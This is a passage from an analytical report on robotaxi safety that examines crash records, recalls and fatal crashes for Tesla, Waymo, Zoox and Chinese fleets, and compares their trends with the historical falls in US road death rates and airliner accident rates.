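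By August 2026, more detail about Tesla's crashes was public. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) described two crashes from mid-June to mid-July in which another driver hit a stationary, empty Tesla. Both still count towards Tesla's crash rate, just as similar crashes count towards Waymo's.

### Tesla's own comparison

In July 2026, Tesla said its cars had driven 380,000 unmonitored miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The federal rules have no "notable" category, and Motorhead counted about three reported crashes a month among the unmonitored cars at the time.

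Tesla was more specific in its first Robotaxi safety report, released in October. According to DoNews' automated news brief *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), the cars had driven 3.1 million miles by 18 October without injuring anyone, setting off an air bag or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Tesla estimated from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four air bag crashes over the same distance.

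The mileage fits Tesla's unmonitored total, so the claim probably leaves out the monitored period and its collision with a cyclist. If human drivers would average nine injury crashes over that distance, a fleet with the same crash rate would have none by chance only about once in 8,000 times. But Tesla's estimate implies a human rate of 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, about twice the Insurance Institute's figure of 1.42 for police-reported injury crashes in Austin. At the Institute's rate, human drivers would average 4.4 injury crashes, and a fleet with that rate would have none about 1% of the time.

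Tesla's count of zero is disputed. Motorhead lists an unmonitored crash in August or September that put someone in hospital. It may have involved the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, which entered service in Austin on 3 September. Cybercabs had eight crashes in the next two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reported that four happened during driverless service, at about 5 mph or less, and that the two that caused injuries happened in faster tests with a driver. If Motorhead's case was one of those tests, Tesla's zero could be correct for its passenger service; otherwise, the count is one. At the Institute's rate for human drivers, one or fewer would happen by chance about 7% of the time, so the advantage over human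 drivers would no longer be clear.

### Eighteen crashes, then six

Motorhead's monthly counts show three unmonitored crashes in each of May, June and July, nine in August and six in September. The newsletter calls this a surge, but the cars were also driving much further. Tesla announced its millionth unmonitored mile on 3 September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*) and had nearly two million by the end of the month. There were therefore about 18 crashes in the first million miles and about six in the second.

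That is a fall of two-thirds, with a 95% interval from 16% to 87%. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time. The interval includes the 40% fall that a 20% learning curve predicts between two equal periods.

A single month is still weak evidence of learning. Late reports could raise September's crash count, and the cars were driving in new places, since Tesla had opened service in three Florida cities in July. Some Cybercab test crashes may also be in the count without the test miles being included in the mileage total.

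Remote driving makes Tesla's record harder to interpret. Motorhead found five crashes, three of them since January 2026, in which an employee was driving the robotaxi remotely, usually after it had stopped or could not continue by itself. Tesla reported the automated system as engaged in all five. These crashes belong in the service's record because passengers are exposed to them, but they partly reflect the performance of remote drivers. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

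Tesla's weekly safety report now includes its unmonitored miles, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Outsiders could use the report to divide Tesla's record into much shorter periods than Waymo's quarterly releases allow. Tesla drove 558,000 unmonitored miles in its best week up to mid-October, compared with Waymo's average of 3.9 million a week in the spring.

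Tesla's larger totals are less useful. On 2 December, it announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it did not say whether this included supervised driving. If the total excludes supervised driving, the fleet must have averaged more than a million miles a week since 18 October, nearly twice its previous highest rate. Dividing the unmonitored crashes by 10 million may therefore understate the crash rate, because some of those miles may have been supervised.

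### Zoox

Zoox, which Amazon owns, carries passengers in a purpose-built vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. It opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in San Francisco that November. Its crashes appear in the federal data with full descriptions, but Zoox publishes no equivalent of Waymo's mileage files, so outsiders cannot calculate a comparable crash rate. California's new mileage reports should eventually make that possible within the state.

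Zoox's recalls are more informative than its crash count. It issued four in 2025, all of them for software.

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 258 | Unexpected hard braking; two motorcyclists had run into the back of Zoox test cars |
| May 2025 | 270 | Wrong prediction of what a car approaching from the side would do, after a crash in Las Vegas |
| May 2025 | 270 | Moving off after a collision when a person might be close to the vehicle |
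| December 2025 | 332 | Crossing the centre line near junctions, or stopping in the path of oncoming traffic |

A company that searches its data carefully will find more faults, so Zoox's four recalls in a year do not mean it is more dangerous than a company with one. Zoox issued the December recall before the fault had caused a crash. The first recall shows why counting who hit whom is not enough. In both motorcycle crashes the Zoox car was struck from behind, but its own braking was the problem.

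### The Chinese fleets

Baidu's Apollo Go is the closest to Waymo in distance driven. In November 2025, Baidu reported 140 million fully driverless kilometres, or about 87 million miles, when Waymo had driven about 127 million. Over that distance, the fleet should have had enough crashes to measure its safety well. In 2024, Baidu said that its cars had insurance claims at one-fourteenth the rate of human drivers, a reduction of 93%. That is close to the Swiss Re results for Waymo, but those studies also gave the number of claims and the miles driven. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether Baidu's ratio is based on enough claims to be reliable.

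In its 2024 stock market filing, Pony.ai reported 33.5 million kilometres of automated driving, of which 3.9 million were driverless. Dividing its driverless crashes by the total distance would understate the driverless crash rate by a factor of almost nine. WeRide has often cited days of operation in its announcements, which do not measure exposure because a fleet of ten cars and a fleet of a thousand both add 365 days a year.

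China's national rules for road testing, issued in 2021, require a company to tell the authorities within 24 hours about a crash that kills or seriously injures someone or wrecks a vehicle. After the police decide who was responsible, the company has five working days to submit a written analysis. Cities add their own rules. The national rules do not require anyone to publish the reports, and China has no public file like NHTSA's.

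The public therefore learns of crashes mainly from videos and news reports. In July 2024, an Apollo Go car hit a pedestrian in Wuhan who was crossing against the light, according to Baidu. Another Apollo Go car drove into a construction pit in Chongqing in August 2025 with a passenger inside. In December 2025, a robotaxi run by Hello, a Chinese bike-share and ride-hailing company, struck two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, and both went to hospital. These reports show that serious failures happen, but they overrepresent dramatic crashes in busy places and can't be used to calculate a crash rate.

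In October 2021, one of Pony.ai's driverless test cars hit a road divider and a sign in Fremont, California. Nobody was hurt, but California suspended the company's driverless permit, and Pony.ai recalled the three cars that had the software. The same crash would probably have been too minor to require an urgent report under China's national rules.

### Using a count without miles

An analyst can sometimes estimate a fleet's maximum mileage even when the company does not publish the actual figure. In March 2026, Electrek put Tesla's Austin fleet at about 35 cars. If each drove no more than 200 miles a day, the fleet drove at most about 210,000 miles a month, so one crash a month would mean at least 4.8 crashes per million miles. This method cannot show that a fleet is safe, because the cars may have driven much less than the maximum.

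Counts of supposedly serious crashes also need careful interpretation. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other party's was. Damage probably doesn't explain so large a gap, because the automated vehicle is usually stationary when it is hit. Companies tow a car that cannot resume automated driving even if the damage is slight. An operator's tow-away count therefore depends partly on how it recovers its cars.

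### Does experience pass between companies?

Injury crashes cannot yet show whether Tesla's starting injury rate was closer to Waymo's early rate or its current one, because those two rates are almost the same. Waymo had about 0.6 injury crashes per million miles in its first 7 million miles and has 0.52 in Austin today. At either rate, Tesla would be expected to have about two injury crashes in its 3.1 million miles, and a count of zero or one would be consistent with both.

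Tesla's record looks less favourable when reported crashes of every severity are counted. Its unmonitored rate of 12 per million miles is above Waymo's average of 7.4, although it lies between Waymo's early rates in Phoenix (6.2) and San Francisco (16.5). Tesla seems to have begun with a higher rate of minor crashes than Waymo has now, despite billions of miles of supervised driving by its customers. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because cities and reporting rules differ, and there is no comparable figure for Zoox or the Chinese fleets.

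Companies can learn from one another through public investigations, recall notices and the people they hire. The details have to be public first, so Tesla's redactions and China's unpublished reports keep lessons from competitors as well as information from the public. But publication may not be enough. Cruise's recall notice of November 2023 described the fault that had made its car drive on after hitting a pedestrian. In May 2025, an electric scooter rider ran into a Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it, and the robotaxi began to move again, though it did not touch the rider a second time. Zoox then recalled its fleet to correct the behaviour, eighteen months after Cruise's recall for a closely related failure.

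## Fatal crashes and faults shared by a whole fleet

The cars in a robotaxi fleet run much the same software, which is why Zoox had to recall all its vehicles to correct one behaviour. A shared fault may cause no crashes for months and then affect hundreds of cars on the same day, so a fleet's average crash rate is a poor measure of that risk. It is also a poor measure of the risk of death, because even the largest fleet has had very few deaths.

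### How many miles without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*).

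If deaths happen independently and at a steady rate, a fleet with that death rate has a probability of e^(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × n) of driving n miles without one. For 95% confidence that the fleet's true rate is lower, this probability must be no more than 5%:

e^(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × n) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo's driverless cars had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. They have been in at least two fatal crashes. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported earlier in the year, they would have passed 275 million miles about a week later. Human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just be convincing evidence of a lower death rate than human drivers'.

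### The two fatal crashes

The first was the San Francisco crash of 19 January 2025, in which a speeding Tesla hit a car, which then bumped an empty, stationary Waymo. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* calls it the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle. Uber's test car in the earlier fatal crash in Tempe had a safety driver.

The second was also in Tempe, at about 1:20 am on 14 September 2025. According to Waymo's federal filing, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, an empty Waymo was slowing to turn right into a parking lot and giving way to a pedestrian on the pavement when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner from behind. The rider fell into the road. A car in the next lane then ran over the rider, who died in hospital. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says* reports that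 the car's driver fled but police caught up with them.

Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death up to June 2026, including the fatal ones, so there cannot have been many other fatal crashes. A further death could be missing from that total only if Waymo had not obtained the police report or if its car had not touched anything.

The RAND calculation requires more miles if any deaths occur. For two deaths, the analyst starts with 6.30, the expected number of deaths at which two or fewer would occur only 5% of the time, and divides it by the human death rate per mile.

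| Deaths | Death-free limit or miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 (millions) | Highest rate consistent with 271.3 million miles (deaths per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 435 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 578 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 711 | 2.86 |

Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, about a third below the human rate. But the true rate could be as high as 2.32, more than twice the human rate. To show that its rate is lower than the human one, Waymo would have to reach 578 million miles without another death, which would take until around the end of 2027 at 4 million miles a week. Even if its true rate were a fifth of the human rate, it would have only about a 50% chance of doing so.

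The 1.09 figure is an imperfect benchmark for Waymo. It counts deaths, whereas a fleet's record counts its vehicles involved in fatal crashes, and many fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle. If there were 1.5 vehicles in fatal crashes for every death, the human rate would be about 1.6 vehicles per 100 million miles, and the mileage required with two fatal crashes would fall from 578 million to 385 million. The national rate also includes rural roads and motorways, where the risk of death is different from the risk on city streets, where Waymo does most of its driving.

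Neither Waymo vehicle seems to have caused its crash, but an analyst who excludes blameless vehicles from Waymo's record must also exclude them from the human record. If that halved the human rate, Waymo's cars would need to drive about 550 million miles without causing a death.

Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths alone, but it has already published human benchmarks for fatal crashes. It plans to make the comparison once it calculates that it has enough mileage to detect a difference. Publishing the benchmarks first makes it harder to choose ones that suit the result. Until then, Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries. If serious injuries were counted alone, a technology that turned injuries into deaths would look safer.

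### How many miles offset one death

Zhao and colleagues consider a company whose cars have driven a long way without a fatal crash and then have one. Nobody finds a design fault, and the company attributes the crash to bad luck. The researchers ask how many more miles the cars would need to drive without a death to restore the earlier level of confidence.

Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts with what an assessor believed before the road tests, based on evidence such as simulations and engineering checks. The assessor might be 90% sure that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Many more detailed sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. In this example, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is only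 10% sure at the start, the cars need 476 million.

A single death greatly increases the distance required. Applying Zhao and colleagues' formula to the first example gives about 1.5 billion further miles without a death, which would take Waymo's cars about seven years at 4 million miles a week. If the earlier death-free record is extremely long, the extra distance approaches 9.2 billion miles.

The requirement is so large because the method interprets the assessor's 90% belief in the least favourable way. After a death, this means assuming that the assessor expected the cars to be almost perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles. Such cars would almost never have a fatal crash, so a death is strong evidence against that expectation. If the assessor had believed that the cars were exactly 100 times safer than human drivers, the extra distance would be about 430 million miles.

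Waymo had driven roughly 50 million driverless miles before the San Francisco crash, so its position was similar to that of the company in the example. But the formula gives every death the same weight. An assessor could reasonably give less weight to a death caused by a speeding driver while the robotaxi waits at a red light, because it provides much less evidence about the software than a death in which the robotaxi runs someone over.

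### The school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped bus. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

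Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on all affected cars by 17 November 2025. It filed a formal recall of more than 3,000 vehicles on 10 December. The fault could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then pass it while the lights were still flashing. That suggests the cars had often detected a reason to stop but misjudged when they could go.

The violations continued on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo passed another school bus in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as open. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026).

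NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified happened after the fix. The update therefore did not solve the problem, but it may still have helped. Waymo's cars drove 127 million driverless miles in the years up to September 2025 and 144 million in the nine months after that, so they probably met many more school buses after the update than before it. If there were 40 incidents before the fix and 60 after it, but three times as many encounters with stopped buses after it, the rate of incidents per encounter would have halved.

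Calculating the real rate would require the number of incidents in each period and the number of stopped buses the cars met. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is hidden, and Waymo's safety data do not include encounters with buses. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, so a later correction may have worked, although a citation requires someone to report the car and an authority to act.

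None of this affected Waymo's crash rate. Its recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. The risk to children was real, but it would appear in a crash record only after a car hit a child.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 am, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA opened an investigation five days later. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) lists one injury and an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of driving system. The public accounts do not connect this crash to the school-bus fault.

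Waymo says its car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, faster than a human driver could have. Judged by the energy of the impact, the software reacted well. A moving car's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so the car had only about an eighth as much energy at 6 mph as at 17 mph.

But a careful driver might have been going more slowly to begin with. The speed limit was 25 mph. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* places the crash 40 feet outside a school zone with a 15 mph limit, during school drop-off. The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) place it inside a school zone.

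Braking from 15 mph instead of 17 mph could have prevented the collision. With the same braking over the same distance, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount whatever its starting speed. By Waymo's figures, its car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is about 15.9. A car that started braking at the same point from below about 16 mph would therefore have stopped before reaching the child.

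Waymo's low overall rate of pedestrian injuries is based on seven crashes, too few to show whether the cars drive too fast near schools.

### Cars that stop in the wrong place

Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 that involved driverless Waymos and caused an injury or set off an air bag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In the crashes where Waymo's software may have contributed, the car had usually driven too cautiously, stopping where it should not have or for too long.

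In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp with no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it safely, but after more than two minutes an SUV trying to do the same collided with a pickup truck. The truck crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain.

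Waymo leaves this crash out of its published crash rate because nothing touched the Waymo. A fleet could therefore cause crashes by blocking roads without raising its crash rate. Some stoppages do harm without causing a crash. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* reports that a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and that such delays rarely appear in federal data.

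A single stopped car is usually a local problem, but a whole fleet can stop at once. In early April 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go service in Wuhan appeared to shut down suddenly. Its robotaxis stopped across the city, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Apollo Go had announced more than 118 million driverless miles two months earlier. That record could not have shown how likely such a shutdown was, because hardly any of those miles would have been driven under the conditions that caused it.

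### One correction and one mistake

Because its cars run the same software, a robotaxi company can use one car's near miss to correct thousands of cars within days. But a wrong correction spreads just as quickly, and so does a rule that is right in most situations and wrong in a few.

The rule for what a car does after a collision is an example of a fault that a whole fleet can share. In 2023, a Cruise car drove on with a woman trapped underneath, and the obvious lesson was that a car should stay still after hitting someone. In November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the car ran over his foot as it braked. It stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off his foot, which was not broken. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its software more cautious about moving because of the Cruise crash. If so, any car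 in the fleet would have stayed put, because they all had the same rule.

Two hypothetical fleets illustrate the effect on a fleet's record. Each has 3,000 cars and drives 600,000 miles a day, and in each an average of three cars a day stop in traffic and need rescuing. In Fleet A, the cars fail independently. In Fleet B, one car a day fails independently, and a shared fault with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing on any given day stops 2,000 cars when it appears.

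| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Stoppages on an ordinary day | 3 | 1 |
| Stoppages on a day when the shared fault appears | – | about 2,001 |
| Long-run average per day | 3 | 3 |
| Long-run average per million miles | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of a day with 20 or more stoppages within a year | about 1 in 30 million | 31% |
| Chance within five years | about 1 in 7 million | 84% |

The two fleets have the same average but could need very different amounts of rescue time. A crew that can rescue ten cars an hour would clear Fleet A's daily stoppages in under 20 minutes. The same crew would need more than eight days to clear the 2,000 cars in Fleet B if they could not be restarted remotely.

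Fleet B will also probably look safer. In 69% of years the shared fault does not appear, and the fleet has about 365 stoppages in 219 million miles, or 1.7 per million. The usual Poisson interval for that count is narrow, about 1.5 to 1.8 per million, but far below the true long-run rate of 5. The formula assumes that failures are independent, and more miles do not correct the error unless they include a day when the shared fault appears. The RAND calculation relies on the same assumption.

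A very bad day can also barely change an annual crash rate. At 4 million miles a week and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's cars have about 0.4 injury crashes a day. Suppose a faulty update made them 50 times as likely to crash, and the company withdrew the update after one day. The cars would have about 19 injury crashes that day, which would be a national scandal. Yet the annual rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.76, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to 80%.

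A company can limit this risk by installing an update on a few cars first, but a small trial may miss even a serious fault. If 1% of the fleet ran the faulty update for a week, those cars would have 1.3 injury crashes on average, and about a one in four chance of having none. A gradual release also does not protect against a fault that is already in every car and appears only when something outside the car fails, such as a network.

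Software updates also weaken the evidence from earlier miles. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, one version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A new version then replaces it. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one, the new version needs about 19 million death-free miles to support the same claim. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the requirement rises to about 170 million. Waymo's fleet could drive 19 million miles in about five weeks, but 170 million would take ten months, and the company would probably have changed the software again by then.

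## The driving records beside those of early cars and airliners

Road deaths and airliner accidents fell greatly over the twentieth century as people drove and flew more. To see whether automated driving is on the same path, this section starts with what each fleet's record contains. The trends below compare separate periods, not running totals.

| System | Exposure | Outcome counted | Trend | Events | Main rival explanation |
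|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo test cars, California | Known | Disengagements | Rate fell | 528 | Companies chose what to report |
| Waymo, driverless | Known | Injury crashes | 18% lower in the newer half | 176 | Chance |
| Waymo, driverless (Insurance Institute) | Known | Possibly police-reportable crashes | 33% lower in 2024 than in 2023 | 63 | Chance |
| Uber test cars | Not by period | All crashes and incidents | None measurable | 37 before the fatal crash | – |
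| Cruise, driverless | Rounded total only | Possibly police-reportable crashes | Count fell from 38 to zero | 41 | Cruise stopped driving |
| Tesla Autopilot | Rates only | Air bag crashes | 36% lower in 2021 than in late 2018 | Not published | Changes in use |
| Tesla FSD (Supervised) | Known | Major collisions | 29% lower in 2025 than in 2024, on matched roads | 488 | Different supervising drivers |
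| Tesla Robotaxi, no monitor | Roughly known | All reported crashes | Two-thirds lower in the second million miles | 24 | Late reports, new cities |
| Zoox | Not published | Possibly police-reportable crashes | None measurable | 10 to the end of 2024 | – |
| Baidu Apollo Go | Total only | Insurance claims | None measurable | Not published | – |

The Zoox count comes from Teoh and colleagues and includes test driving. No row combines companies, because an industry's average crash rate can fall simply because an operator with a poor record leaves.

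The drops in Tesla's FSD and Robotaxi crash rates are unlikely to be due to chance, but human supervisors affect the FSD rate, and the Robotaxi rate is based on just 24 crashes.

### Deaths on American roads

The Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) gives US deaths and miles for every year from 1900 to 2024. For 2025, NHTSA estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* identifies 1923 as the first year miles driven were estimated, which makes it a sensible starting point.

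The death rate fell about 95%, from 21.02 in 1923 to 1.10 in 2025. Americans had driven about 463 billion miles by the end of 1923 and about 156 trillion by the end of 2025, so the total doubled 8.4 times. The average fall per doubling is therefore 1 − (1.10 ÷ 21.02)^(1/8.4), or 30%. Using the Council's own lower rate for 1923, 18.65, gives 29%.

| Period | Deaths per 100 million miles | Doublings of total miles | Fall per doubling | Fall per year |
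|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1923–1941 | 21.02 to 11.43 | 3.2 | 17% | 3.3% |
| 1941–1961 | 11.43 to 4.92 | 1.7 | 39% | 4.1% |
| 1961–1980 | 4.92 to 3.35 | 1.4 | 25% | 2.0% |
| 1980–2014 | 3.35 to 1.08 | 1.7 | 48% | 3.3% |
| 2014–2025 | 1.08 to 1.10 | 0.4 | None | None |
| 1923–2025 | 21.02 to 1.10 | 8.4 | 30% | 2.9% |

Until 2014, the fall per year was steadier than the fall per doubling. We would expect this if much of the improvement came from seat belts, better roads, drink-driving laws and emergency medicine, which arrived over the decades regardless of how many miles people drove. The 30% figure doesn't show that the driving itself caused the fall.

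Before 1923, by contrast, the death rate clearly did not fall smoothly, though the mileage figures for those early years are rough. By the end of 1901, American motor vehicles had covered 270 million miles in total, almost exactly the driverless distance Waymo had reached by June 2026. The death rate in 1901 was 31.76. It dipped for a few years, rose to 45.33 in 1909 and did not stay below its 1901 level until 1916, after total mileage had doubled more than eight times. Measured from 1901 instead of 1923, the death rate fell by an average of only 16% per doubling, over 19 doublings.

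### Fatal accidents in jet airliners

Airliners had more than 35 fatal accidents per million flights in 1959 and fewer than 5 in 1969, according to Boeing data cited in Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*.

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025. It gives 998 million departures since 1959, and an earlier edition, reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, gave 686 million by the end of 2014. Subtracting the earlier total and an allowance for 2015 leaves about 285 million departures from 2016 to 2025, or about 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures. The rate has fallen by more than 99% since 1959.

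The number of doublings is less certain because these sources do not give total departures for the early years. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) puts jet flights at 1.8 million in 1965 and 8.3 million in 1975. If there were about 100,000 in 1959 and the number grew at a steady rate between these years, jets had made about 15 million flights in total by the end of 1969.

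| Period | Fatal accidents per million flights | Doublings of total flights (estimated) | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1969 | Over 35 to under 5 | 7 | About 24% |
| 1969–2025 | Under 5 to 0.11 | 6 | About 47% |
| 1959–2025 | Over 35 to 0.11 | 13 | About 35% |

The overall figure stays between 33% and 37% even if the guess for 1959 is halved or doubled. The 1959 rate itself is uncertain, since 35 accidents per million flights would mean only three or four accidents in 100,000 flights.

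Recent figures also depend on which accidents and aircraft are counted. Boeing and Airbus leave out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because its cause is still unclassified. Including it would raise Boeing's ten-year count from 31 to 32. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, or 0.18 per million, but it counts turboprops as well as jets.

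As with cars, experience alone doesn't explain the timing well. Boeing reports that the fatal accident rate fell by 60% between the last two decades, while total departures grew by about half a doubling. If experience alone explained the drop, each doubling would have to cut the rate by 83%. New aircraft are a more plausible cause.

| Generation of jet | In service from | Main advance | Fatal accidents per million flights (ten-year average) |
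|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 in the early 1980s |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 in the late 2000s |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, terrain warnings | 0.14 in 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 in 2025 |

After decades of service, second-generation airliners still had a rate about eight times the current rate of the third generation. Airbus links particular advances to reductions in certain kinds of accident. Crashes in which a working aircraft flew into the ground were 87% rarer in the third generation than in the second, and crashes after a loss of control in flight were 91% rarer in the fourth than in the third.

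Airbus has an interest in this explanation, because its aircraft make 79% of the fourth generation's flights. Older jets may also end up with airlines that have less money for training and maintenance. But if design accounts for even half of the difference, much of the airliner curve consists of steps from one generation of aircraft to the next, which look smooth because airlines replace their fleets gradually.

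### Starting below the human rate

Comparing the older records directly with automated driving mixes different measures, because the older records count deaths and Waymo's counts crashes with injuries. Deaths can become rarer because more people survive their crashes. Death and injury rates can change by different amounts even on the same roads. Between 2022 and 2024, the US death rate per mile fell by 11%, while the number of people injured per mile barely changed.

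The starting points differ even more. Ninety people died in the first 270 million miles of American motoring, whereas Waymo's cars had been in at least two fatal crashes after about the same distance. Early motorists learned on public roads, in cars with poor brakes and under few rules, while Waymo removed the driver only after years of test driving and had the benefit of a century of road engineering.

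In its first published driverless miles, Waymo had an injury crash rate about 80% below the human benchmark. Deaths per mile on American roads took from 1923 to 1973 to fall by 80%. One figure measures injury crashes and the other deaths, but the comparison gives an idea of how much improvement came before Waymo's driverless record began.

When a crash rate starts low, the same percentage improvement prevents fewer crashes. Over 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 377 injury crashes at Waymo's current benchmark, and a 30% improvement would prevent 113 of them. Waymo's cars would have about 67, of which a 30% improvement would prevent 20. That improvement would also be harder to detect, because a drop from 67 to 47 just misses the usual 95% standard for statistical significance, while a drop from 377 to 264 is far too large to be chance.

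The crash rate can keep falling by the same percentage as crashes become rarer. A power law predicts the same percentage fall for each doubling of experience, however low the rate already is, and airliners kept improving quickly when fatal accidents were already very rare. The percentage shrinks only if something keeps part of the crash rate from falling.

### Crashes that other drivers cause

Other drivers' mistakes limit how far a robotaxi's crash record can improve, because a change to its own software can't correct them. The records of early cars and airliners had no comparable limit. The national road death rate covers every vehicle, so when drivers in general become safer, both sides of every possible collision improve. Airliners rarely collide with other aircraft, although one did hit a US Army helicopter in January 2025.

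Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's cars were, or might have been, the main contributor in 10 of 64 crashes. If the same share applies to injury crashes, Waymo's own driving accounts for about 0.10 of its 0.67 per million miles, and other people's driving accounts for 0.57. If learning reduces only Waymo's part, by 20% with each doubling of total miles driven, that part will be down by two-thirds after five doublings, at almost 9 billion miles. The total will have fallen only from 0.67 to 0.60, or about 2% per doubling.

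The rest can fall if other vehicles become automated too. The next table assumes that all the other parties are vehicles and that, once automated, they would cause crashes involving a robotaxi at the same low rate of 0.10.

| Other traffic that is automated | Crashes others cause (per million miles) | Crashes the robotaxi causes | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.67 | – |
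| 10% | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.62 | −7% |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.44 | −35% |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −63% |

Large gains from this source are a long way off, because Waymo drives 4 million miles a week, or about one in every 16,000 miles that Americans travel by road.

The lower limit on crashes is less fixed than this arithmetic implies, because Waymo's cars already seem to avoid many crashes that other drivers would have started, especially at intersections. Front-to-rear crashes are probably much harder to reduce.

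### The case for a continuing fall

Every crash rate in the first table that can be divided into periods has fallen, and Waymo's injury crash rate fell in all four of its larger cities. Tesla's FSD crash rate fell about 21% per doubling, less than the road average since 1923 but more than the average since 1901.

The older series also show that a lack of early improvement is weak evidence that safety will not improve later. An observer of American roads in 1909 would have seen the death rate rise by 43% over five doublings of mileage, yet motoring later became safer. But millions of new drivers and much faster cars could have hidden a good deal of learning in early motoring, and robotaxis are not changing in those ways.

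Safety may also improve more with calendar time than with miles driven. Waymo's total driverless mileage doubled more than five times in the 32 months to June 2026. If its crash rate had fallen at the roads' average of 2.9% a year, it would have dropped by about 7% in that time. At the airliners' pace since 1969, roughly 7% a year, it would have dropped by about 18%. Waymo's record is too small to detect either decline, so if calendar time is the right comparison, its crash rate could be falling as fast as those of cars and airliners did without anyone being able to tell.

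### The case for a jump and then a level stretch

An initial jump in safety is much better established than any later improvement. Waymo's injury crash rate has stayed about 80% below the human benchmark since its first published driverless miles, and even FSD's improvement looks like a single drop at the start of 2025.

This shape would follow if safety improved fastest during testing, and crashes caused by other drivers then kept the crash rate from falling much further. People who bought early cars or flew on the first jets did so while safety was still improving fastest.

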